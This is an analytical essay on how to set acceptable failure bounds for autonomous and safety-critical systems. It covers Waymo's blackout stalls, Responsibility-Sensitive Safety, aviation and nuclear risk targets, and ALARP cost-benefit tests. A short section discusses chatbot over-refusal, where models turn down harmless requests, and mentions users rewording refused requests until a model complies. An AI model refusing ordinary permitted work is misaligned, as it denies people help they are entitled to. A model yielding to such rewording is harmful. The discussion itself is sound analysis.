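On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many of them asked for confirmation that a backlog of requests formed. The company had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road.

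Cars stopped at junctions and sometimes in the middle of them. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says in its account of a March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 cars stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's description is more plausible, because Fortune (2025) put Waymo's local fleet in the hundreds, so many cars probably stalled more than once. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand.

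At least three of the cars also got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters found their route blocked on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That may be accurate, but it gives little indication of how serious the obstructions were, and the company would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

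Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, so they were not under a rule that forbade all risk. They stalled because a safeguard that worked for one car at a time failed when hundreds needed it at once. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's product director for driving behaviour, who blamed both the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach to intersections with fully dark traffic signals". The stalled cars also trapped one another. A comment by Stanford CIS, a Stanford centre that studies law and technology, suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

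The episode therefore supports the argument for bounds only in part, by showing that stopping can move a risk instead of removing it. Each request for confirmation may have made one car's crossing a little safer, but the delay affected whoever was waiting for the ambulance. A taxi that blocks a fire engine would still meet a target that counts only the taxi's own collisions.

Waymo's remedy was to let its cars proceed with less checking. Wang reports that the company can now send information about a regional outage to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals do not need to request a check. This information may improve the cars' decisions. But Waymo also gave up a check it had once thought worthwhile, and so accepted whatever risk the check had removed. Waymo's account gives no figure for that risk, and a defender of explicit bounds would ask for one.

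### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Chatbots can fail in a similar way. Developers train language models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, and a model that refused everything would satisfy that rule as fully as a parked shuttle satisfies Rule A. Developers call it over-refusal when a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which only means stopping a running program.

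Better training can teach a model what programmers mean by "kill", so avoiding this kind of refusal requires no allowance for risk. But a parent who has just cleaned the bathroom and someone who plans to poison a neighbour might both ask, in the same words, which household products are dangerous to mix, and no model can tell them apart from the question alone. A developer who insists that the model must never help a poisoner has to make it refuse everyone who asks. If the developer accepts that a small share of the answers will go to poisoners, the model can answer, and the developer can weigh that share against how much the answer would help a poisoner.

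A bound of this kind is harder to define for a chatbot than for a shuttle, because some users reword a refused request until the model complies, much as attackers search a program for faults. The share of harmful requests that succeed therefore depends on how hard people try.

### What better models can and cannot cure

The findings of Trautman and Krause are also the best evidence against the deadlock argument. If robots freeze because their designers left human cooperation out of the model, the designers should correct the model before asking to be allowed some probability of collision. Better models have removed a good deal of freezing. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy 2020) reported that a new method for moving through crowds reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios, compared with earlier methods. Althoff likewise found that risk estimates become less conservative when they account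 for people avoiding the robot. In Trautman's dining hall, six people steering the same robot by remote control did better than the planners at every crowd density, so the planners had evidently missed safe routes.

But expecting cooperation means predicting what people will probably do. A pedestrian who usually steps aside may be looking at a phone, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover that possibility. Under such a guarantee, the planner can't rely on people to make room unless its designers assume that they always will. Without that assumption, relying on them means accepting some probability that they won't. Predicting people more accurately reduced unsafe runs from 63% to 19%, but the robot's safety still depended on those predictions coming true. Trautman's cooperative planner also stopped being safe in crowds above about 0.8 people per square metre.

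Better models mostly lower the smallest risk at which a machine can act. For the shuttle, longer-range sensors would rule out more of the cars that might be beyond its view. A traffic light would do more, though drivers sometimes run red lights. Each improvement lets designers choose a smaller ε and still have a shuttle that turns, but none brings the smallest workable ε to zero while the shuttle shares the road with people who can do as they like.

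The deadlock argument shows that the machine must take some risk in order to act, but not that the risk is acceptable. It leaves open the moral question of whether anyone may accept that risk on behalf of the people in the oncoming cars. It also assumes that the machine ought to act. If the safest possible turn at a blind junction carried a one in a thousand chance of a crash, a sensible operator would send the shuttle by another road.

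## The case for proving blameless conduct instead of zero accidents

When a lorry runs into a parked shuttle, the shuttle has been in a collision it did not cause. Because of this distinction, some engineers have changed the property they want proved from "never collides" to "never causes a collision".

The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start with a car on a motorway with other vehicles close on every side. If one of them swerves into the car, no action the car takes can guarantee its safety. This situation arises on any road with more than two lanes in one direction, so a car that had to avoid it could not drive in normal traffic. They also rejected road testing as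 the main evidence, because showing a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every software change.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) draws on tort law, under which people who do things that could harm others have a duty to take reasonable precautions. Drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about what others will do. RSS turns one interpretation of reasonable care into mathematics.

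### Three demands and five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require three things of such an interpretation. It must be sound, meaning that it assigns blame as people would, and they also wanted to prove that no accidents would happen if everybody followed it. It must be useful, so that a car does not drive so defensively that it blocks traffic. A rule that let a car change lanes only when nobody else had to slow down would not be useful in this sense. And it must be efficiently verifiable, because an innocent-looking action may lead to an accident much later, and no verifier can search every possible future.

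The interpretation consists of five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you change lanes.
3. Do not take priority unless others give it to you.
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Under the right-of-way rule, for example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to stop.

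### The minimum following distance

The rule against hitting the car in front shows how the mathematics works. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates until then. After that it brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. With the rear car at speed *v₁* and the front car at *v₂*, the smallest safe gap is

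*d* = *v₁ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v₁* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v₂*² / 2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *ρ* (rho) is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it must then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The rear car travels *v₁ρ* + ½*aρ*² before it brakes and (*v₁* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* while braking. The front car travels *v₂*² / 2*B* before it stops.

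One car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 21 metres while responding and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres, so the smallest safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

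When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. After the response time, the car brakes at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and when it becomes unsafe, the proper response ends in a safe gap or a standstill without contact. The same reasoning covers each later dangerous moment of the journey. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this reduces future safety to a condition the car can check now.

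Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define similar distances for sideways movement, oncoming traffic, junctions and pedestrians. A car considers each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. They chose the duties so that these limits never conflict. If a front car also had a duty to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same moment. They prove that no collision can occur if all road users comply with the chosen duties.

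### The probability behind a "reasonable" limit

The rear car cannot know how hard the car in front is able to brake, so the proof relies on an assumed limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high limit makes the assumption more reliable and the driving more defensive. They want regulators to settle the values. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the gap and on how much traffic a lane can carry:

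| Assumption | Smallest safe gap at 20 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m | 830 |
| Response takes 0.3 s, as in an example Hasuo gives | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Rear car can rely on only 2 m/s² of braking | 117 m | 590 |

The last column assumes that all cars are five metres long and keep the minimum gap. Each row after the first changes one assumption in the example.

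Suppose a car keeps the 56.5-metre gap and the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s². In the formula's worst case, the rear car is five metres short of the space it needs and hits the front car at about 23 km/h. It may still avoid the crash by braking harder than 4 m/s², and the rule on avoiding accidents requires it to try, but the proof no longer covers this situation.

Since the proof rules out a collision whenever its assumptions hold, the probability of a collision is at most the probability that one of them fails. The limits therefore imply a bound on the probability of failure even if nobody states it, as does the top speed assumed for cars at the shuttle's junction. For example, using invented figures, suppose that a car meets a sharply braking driver once every 100 hours, and that one such driver in 1,000 brakes harder than 8 m/s² but only one in 100,000 brakes harder than 10 m/s². The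 assumption then fails once in 100,000 hours with a limit of 8, and once in 10 million hours with a limit of 10. Choosing 8 shortens the required following distance by five metres but makes the bound 100 times as high.

The choice of braking limit also affects who is to blame for a crash. RSS forbids drivers to brake harder than the limit. If a driver brakes at 9 m/s² for a child and is hit from behind, she is at fault under a limit of 8 m/s², but the driver behind is at fault under a limit of 10 m/s². Hasuo compares such limits with ruling out the possibility that a comet hits the car in front. The comparison is fair for assigning responsibility, because a driver need not prepare for either event, but it is misleading about risk, because hard braking is far more common than comet strikes.

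Real roads make the limits harder to choose. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that variation in driving conditions makes it hard to guarantee safety while leaving the car free enough to drive. It relies on selecting a set of operating conditions rather than running probability distributions through the formula. The probability that this set includes the car's actual conditions remains uncertain, and an explicit target would have to state it.

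### How sensors bring back an explicit bound

The RSS proof assumes that the car knows where everything is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensors make mistakes and that hardware and software can fail, so they set a target of one accident caused by the car per billion hours. Their comparison figure for human drivers is one fatality per million hours, whoever caused the crash. Meeting the target would not by itself make travel a thousand times safer, because the car would still be in crashes that other people caused.

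To avoid testing for a billion hours, they propose three separate sensing subsystems, such as camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each judges whether a situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority, so it misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Let each subsystem miss a danger with probability at most *p* per hour. If their errors are independent, any given pair misses together with probability at most *p*². There are three pairs, which gives at most 3*p*². False alarms, which can make the car brake hard for no reason, add another 3*p*². A factor *c* allows for some connection between the errors, so the total is at most

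6*cp*².

If *c* is 1, a total of one in a billion requires a *p* of about 1.3 in 100,000 hours. Testers can look for errors that frequent in about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, the figure Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give. But 100,000 hours without an error would support this value of *p* with only about 73% confidence. Reaching 95% would take some 232,000 hours, which is still a tiny fraction of a billion.

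The weak point is the assumption that the subsystems fail independently. If one in 1,000 of a subsystem's misses had a cause that also made a second subsystem miss, the two would miss together about 1.3 times in 100 million hours, which is 13 times the whole target. If every miss had a shared cause, the three subsystems would be no better than one, and the miss rate would be about 13,000 times the target.

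Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend independence by reasoning about how sensors fail. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects and lidar tends to detect objects that are not there. This is plausible, but they do not measure *c*. Measuring it directly would mean counting joint errors, but if the subsystems were independent and just met the required *p*, each pair would miss a danger together only about once in six billion hours. Testers can search for shared causes by driving in fog or heavy rain, but only for the causes they think of. The calculation also leaves out the hardware and software failures that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list.

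The guarantee for a whole RSS car is therefore probabilistic, like the shuttle's, however good the proof for its planning.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

The original proofs were done by hand. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the basic rules for a straight road precisely enough for a proof checker, and found several inconsistencies in doing so. They also noted that the original formula assumes each car always knows the others' exact speeds, but real sensors have a delay. None of the nine automatic verification tools they considered could represent the problems.

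Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with a computer's discrete decisions. Their model lets the controller choose any acceleration within the limits while the gap is safe and requires a proper response otherwise, so the theorem covers every controller that follows these rules. The main idea of the proof is that the rear car's stopping point always stays behind the front car's. They proved a similar result for two cars driving towards each other in one lane.

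They also proved that the distance is the smallest that works. With any shorter gap, some behaviour that the model permits ends in a crash. Any excess caution in RSS following distances therefore comes from the chosen limits and the worst case they describe, not from the formula.

Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for future work, and their theorem holds only for a simple model of motion. Including tyre friction, for example, would make the equations much harder to reason about. To detect when reality departs from the model, they generate a monitor that checks whether the model allows each step the car takes. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating when it should already have been braking. The monitor raised an alarm at that moment, early enough for a proper response to prevent the collision.

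### Harm without blame

Machine-checked proofs cannot settle whether RSS assigns blame correctly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined this by translating some of the rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They found that the right-of-way rule forbids drivers from taking priority but does not require anyone to give it. Four cars at a junction could all wait forever without breaking the rule, which is another deadlock. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a duty on the whole group to let somebody go.

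Their main criticism is that RSS checks each neighbour separately and so ignores accidents between other people. A car that repeatedly brakes for no good reason may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. The first car may have kept every distance that RSS requires. In their logic, a car has brought about such an accident if it could have refrained from doing so and did not.

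The formal result is narrower than the example. In this logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action makes the accident certain whatever the others do. Repeated braking does not meet that condition, because a driver who keeps a safe distance can cope with it. The example is still persuasive without the logic. A duty to consider such effects would be hard to add, because the separate checks keep the duties free of contradiction and the proof simple.

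RSS also permits accidents in which nobody involved is clearly at fault. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 m/s², the following car would have needed a gap of about 45 metres to be sure of stopping. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that too much to demand on a motorway, so they let the following car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of him. If the driver ahead was too close, he has broken the rules but was not in the crash. Roohi and colleagues had required at least one party to every accident to bear the blame, because otherwise a policy that prevents no accidents could leave everybody blameless.

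Pedestrians raise a harder moral question. If someone is waiting at a red pedestrian light, RSS lets a car with a green light pass at normal speed. If that person steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Many careful drivers would slow down if the person were a small child. RSS could require this by setting different limits for children, but somebody would have to decide how likely a child must be to run out before cars should slow down.

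### Safety layers and standards

RSS restricts what a car may do without prescribing how it chooses among the permitted actions. Engineers can therefore use it as a safety layer, a simple component that checks a more complicated planner and brakes when the distance condition is about to fail. The planner can then be an unverified neural network. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models an RSS-based architecture in Event-B, a method for developing a design in steps with a proof for each. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any communication delay adds to the response time and so lengthens the safe gap.

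*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS as a starting point for tests. It describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which is desirable for a car on the road but unhelpful when searching for difficult test cases. It replaces them with physical limits and looks for situations in which a car could avoid a crash but the driving software under test does not.

Standards bodies have been interested in RSS partly because of liability. Hasuo notes that manufacturers do not know where their responsibility ends, and that this uncertainty may hold back driverless cars. Under RSS, a car that follows the principles is not responsible for an accident. The standards bodies ISO, UL and SAE have all worked on defining the limits of responsibility, and Hasuo considers the work towards the IEEE 2846 standard the most notable effort in which people have advocated RSS. He also considers it unrealistic to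 expect RSS to end accidents, because human drivers will go on breaking the rules.

Regulators who ask whether a car drives as well as a careful human have to make similar choices about what a driver may assume. A standard can give every car the same assumptions, which makes cars more predictable to one another. But someone still has to choose between 8 and 10 m/s², and so decide how much road space is worth giving up to make a crash less likely.

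## The case for letting costs and benefits set the bound

Advocates of cost-benefit analysis think every failure bound, like the braking limit in RSS, trades safety against something else people value, and they want engineers and regulators to make the trade openly. They estimate what the next reduction in risk would cost and how many deaths it would prevent, and stop lowering the bound when preventing one more death becomes too expensive.

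### Why safety spending needs a limit

Suppose a transport authority has £10 million to spend on safety. Barriers at level crossings would prevent one death for every £1 million, while an extra backup computer on trains that are already reliable would prevent one for every £50 million. (These figures are invented.) The authority can expect to prevent ten deaths with barriers or 0.2 with computers. If a regulator sets a bound for trains that only the extra computer can meet, the authority has to spend the money on computers, and about ten people die at level crossings whom barriers would have saved.

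The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* applies this reasoning to public spending in general. It recommends wider use of evidence-based values for preventing a death, which would increase safety work in some areas and reduce it where the benefits do not justify the cost.

A strict bound can also rule out a useful machine, because one that fails more often than the bound allows may still fail less often than the people or equipment it would replace.

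The shuttle fleet from the earlier example shows how costs and benefits can set the bound. Its 1,000 vehicles have a bound of one collision in ten million turns, or 3.65 collisions a year. Suppose that a better sensor would halve the risk, that one collision in 20 kills somebody, and that the operator will spend up to £2 million to prevent a death. The sensor would prevent about 1.8 collisions and 0.09 deaths a year, which is worth about £180,000, or £180 per shuttle. If the sensor costs £100 per shuttle per year, the operator should fit it and lower the bound, but at £1,000 the operator should do so only if the injuries and damage it prevents make up the difference.

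The size of the fleet also matters. A software change that halves the risk and costs £100,000 a year in total is worth making for 1,000 shuttles but not for 100, because the smaller fleet gains only £18,000 a year. On this reasoning, no single ε is correct for a turn across traffic.

The argument about lives lost elsewhere is strongest where one body pays for everything, as a highways agency does for its roads. If a chemical company saves £50 million by leaving out a backup system, most of the money goes to customers and shareholders, and none goes to the highways agency. The money still has other uses, but the company can't claim that its saving prevents deaths.

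### Farmer and Starr

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority was one of two engineers who gave the idea its modern form in the 1960s. In 1967 he objected to dividing reactor accidents into credible ones, which a design had to withstand, and incredible ones, which designers could ignore. He plotted the size of a radioactive release against its frequency and drew a line that no accident should cross. A release ten times as large had to be more than ten times as rare. The line gave every accident a permitted frequency above zero.

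Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, asked in a 1969 article in *Science* how much risk society accepts for a benefit. He compared death rates per hour of exposure with the monetary value of activities such as driving, flying and hunting. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. Starr's method assumes that people's behaviour shows which risks they find acceptable, although they may not know the risks or may have no alternative.

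### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation has the best-known bound. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces it to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so system failures should cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours.
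3. An aircraft has at most about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, meaning that they would normally destroy it and kill many people.
4. Sharing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

The officials introduced the last two steps because adding up every hazard on the aircraft was impractical. The estimates of a tenth and 100 were rough, but the FAA has kept the resulting figure.

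Less serious failures have looser bounds. A failure that could kill a small number of people is allowed about once in ten million hours, and one that might injure people about once in 100,000 hours.

Pike, a computer scientist, gives a second derivation, taken from John Rushby. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about ten million hours. With ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour on each failure is supposed to mean that none occurs in the life of the fleet. But a hundred failure conditions at that rate, over ten million hours, give an expected total of one catastrophe and a 63% chance of at least one. For a fleet ten times as large, the expected total is ten.

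Besides limiting the probability of failure, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It warns that the probability limits are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It has kept the limits because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe. This record supports the rules as a whole, but it can't show how much of the safety comes from the probability limits.

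Neither derivation includes a cost. A cost-benefit analyst would ask what changing the bound would be worth. If one failure condition would kill 200 people, the expected number of deaths from it in Pike's fleet is two at 10⁻⁹ per hour. Tightening the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ would prevent 1.8 of them, worth £3.6 million at £2 million each, or £36,000 per aircraft. Relaxing it to 10⁻⁸ would add 18 deaths, a loss of £360,000 per aircraft. Manufacturers would have to compare these sums with the cost of redesigning the system, and the answer would probably differ between systems.

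### Criteria for reactors, factories and railways

Nuclear regulators start from the risk to a person. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says accidents at a site should not expose anyone outside it to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year (the Basic Safety Level), and it aims for one in a million (the Basic Safety Objective). For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are stricter, at one in 100,000 and one in ten million a year.

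The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals state that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of prompt death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Engineers can't easily test a design against these goals, so the Commission also uses simpler figures, such as one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. It considers costs separately. It requires adequate protection whatever the cost, but it may demand further improvements to an existing plant only if the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the expense.

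IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts them into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Failures per demand, for systems that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems that act continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
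| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

An engineer works out the level from the risk reduction a plant needs. Suppose pressure in a chemical vessel would get out of control once in ten years, and the company tolerates a rupture once in 50,000 years. An automatic shutdown system may then fail on one demand in 5,000, which puts it at level 3. If the company adds an independent relief valve that fails one time in 20, the shutdown system may fail on one demand in 250, and level 2 is enough. The company can therefore choose the cheaper combination. But the standard does not set how often a rupture is tolerable, so the company or its regulator still has to justify the figure of 50,000 years.

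French railways developed a rule that needs no such figure. A new system must be at least as good overall as an equivalent existing one. Because the comparison is overall, a new metro can have more risk at its doors if platform screens remove more risk elsewhere. The rule is easy to explain and prevents safety from getting worse, but it can't be applied to a system that has no predecessor. It can also block a worthwhile project. A cheap new line that is slightly more dangerous than existing trains would fail the test even if it drew thousands of people out of cars, which are more dangerous still.

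### As low as reasonably practicable

British law makes cost part of an employer's safety duty. The duty goes back to Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). A miner died when the side of an unsupported underground road gave way, and the Board argued that shoring up every road would cost too much. The Court of Appeal found against it. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reproduces the court's reasoning. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and is excused only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

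The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say that the remaining risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Employers have to prove that they have done enough, and HSE quotes a judgment that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

HSE applies the duty within a framework called the Tolerability of Risk, which sorts risks into three bands. HSE first developed the framework for nuclear power and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

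- Risks above one in 1,000 a year for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, are normally unacceptable whatever the benefit.
- Between those limits and one in a million a year, a risk is tolerable if it is ALARP.
- Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for more. The legal duty still applies, so an employer should take a cheap precaution even here.

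Cost-benefit analysis has a limited role in this system. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice first, and does not let them use a calculation to undermine that practice or rely on a calculation alone. Calculation matters most where good practice does not exist or does not fit, which is often the case for new technology.

### Does a £2 million measure have to be fitted?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a fraction. A company may decline a measure if

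cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The factor is above 1 and rises with the risk, so the test favours safety. The courts have never set its size. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from the figures HSE had submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

Suppose a measure costs £2 million and would prevent 0.3 expected deaths. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £0.6 million, and the cost is 3.3 times the benefit. The measure is required if the rule is to spend up to 10 times the benefit, but not if the limit is 3 times.

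HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives a higher value of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output. This increase of only 13% raises the benefit to £0.68 million and lowers the ratio to 2.9, so a factor of 3 now requires the measure, which reverses the decision.

Other reasonable changes also affect the result. The deaths might be spread evenly over 30 years, with the whole cost falling at the start. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5% a year, below the usual 3.5%, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. The measure might also save the company money on repairs, which HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts from the cost. Or an analyst might use €4.3 million per death, which EUROCONTROL's *Value of a statistical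 injury* takes from a 2019 European Commission handbook, converted here at 85 pence to the euro.

| Assumption | Net cost | Benefit | Ratio | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million per death | £2.0m | £0.60m | 3.3 | May decline | May decline | Must fit |
| HSE's current value | £2.0m | £0.68m | 2.9 | May decline | Must fit | Must fit |
| Current value, deaths spread over 30 years | £2.0m | £0.54m | 3.7 | May decline | May decline | Must fit |
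| Current value, £0.5m saved on repairs | £1.5m | £0.68m | 2.2 | May decline | Must fit | Must fit |
| European value | £2.0m | £1.10m | 1.8 | Must fit | Must fit | Must fit |

HSE asks companies to vary their assumptions in this way. Here the calculation is inconclusive at a factor of 2 or 3, but the measure is clearly required at a factor of 10.

The value of preventing a death is an average of what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate such sums partly from surveys. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, from the British transport research company TRL, notes that the method behind the willingness-to-pay part of the UK road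 figure had not changed since 1997. Some critics reject any such price on moral grounds, which the next section discusses.

The disproportion factor does not fit well with the argument about limited money. At a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £22.6 million to prevent one death, ten times the official value. An economist trying to save as many lives as possible would spend that money where it prevents ten deaths. The usual defence of the factor is that the company profits from a risk that others bear, and may underestimate it. A factor well above 1 protects people against both. ALARP is therefore a compromise between cost-benefit analysis and a duty to the people at risk.

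### A ceiling or a continuing duty

A fixed bound lets an engineer stop once the system meets it, while ALARP requires the engineer to keep looking for reasonable improvements. That requirement partly answers the worry that a permitted failure rate weakens the search for faults. Under ALARP, a company that finds a rare fault has to repair it, even if the system already meets its bound, unless the repair would cost grossly more than it is worth.

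ALARP does not set out in advance a claim that verification could prove, and what is reasonably practicable changes as technology becomes cheaper. By itself, it also allows a large risk that would be very expensive to reduce, which is why HSE adds an upper limit. In practice a regulator needs both a ceiling that engineers can verify and a duty to reduce risk further where they reasonably can.

A European directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, without mentioning cost. In case C-127/05, the European Commission argued that the British duty, which applies only "so far as is reasonably practicable", fell short of this. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007 because the Commission had not proved its claim, without endorsing the British rule as ideal. A ruling for the Commission would have cast doubt on the whole practice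 of weighing risk against cost.

Since then, most of the pressure in Britain has come from people who find the duty too strict. Burges Salmon, a law firm, quotes a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, Baker v Quantum, which called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce's report to the prime minister on how to build nuclear plants without compromising safety, proposes replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Its summary (UK government, 2025) also recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk.

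In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* accepted that nuclear regulation had become overly cautious. Ministers told Parliament that an independent panel would review the Tolerability of Risk framework, and Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Defining the phrase could mean keeping it, which is not what the taskforce proposed. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) raises the concern that the changes may reduce regulatory independence.

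If "proportionate" came to mean that costs should not exceed benefits, no company would have to fit the £2 million measure in any row of the table.

### Software inside the calculation

Companies that apply ALARP to a whole plant need a failure rate for each part, including the software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows what goes wrong without one, using a system with three components. A is software, B is a mechanical backup with a failure rate of one in 100, and C is a mechanical part with a failure rate of one in 100,000. The system fails if C fails, or if A and B both fail.

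Engineers often give software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹. On that assumption A and B almost never fail together and C causes nearly all the risk, so the company spends its money on C. But suppose the evidence supports a software failure rate no lower than one in 100. A and B then fail together once in 10,000, ten times as often as C fails. Halving C's failure rate would reduce total risk by less than 5%, whereas halving the software's would reduce it by 45%. The company has spent its money in the wrong place, and its claim that the risk is ALARP is doubtful.

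Ashmore admits that nobody allocates a budget by such a simple sum, and he thinks an estimate within a factor of ten would be good enough. Some small programs allow a more precise estimate. His test equipment ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could test every possible value of a 27-bit input in under four hours. Other software is too large or runs continuously, which makes small failure rates much harder to show, so Ashmore doubts that standards will ever require such figures. A company that does only what the standard requires may therefore miss cheap ways to reduce risk.

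### Learned models

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, extend the calculation to machine learning, using the example of a neural network that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds. They define the risk of using a model as its expected cost across all the situations it may encounter, and they compare three ways of checking a weld. An inspector can examine every image for £350, the network can decide alone, or the network can decide but refer images that seem to show either of the two most serious kinds of fault to the inspector. They assume that the inspector never makes a mistake, to make the comparison as hard as possible for the network.

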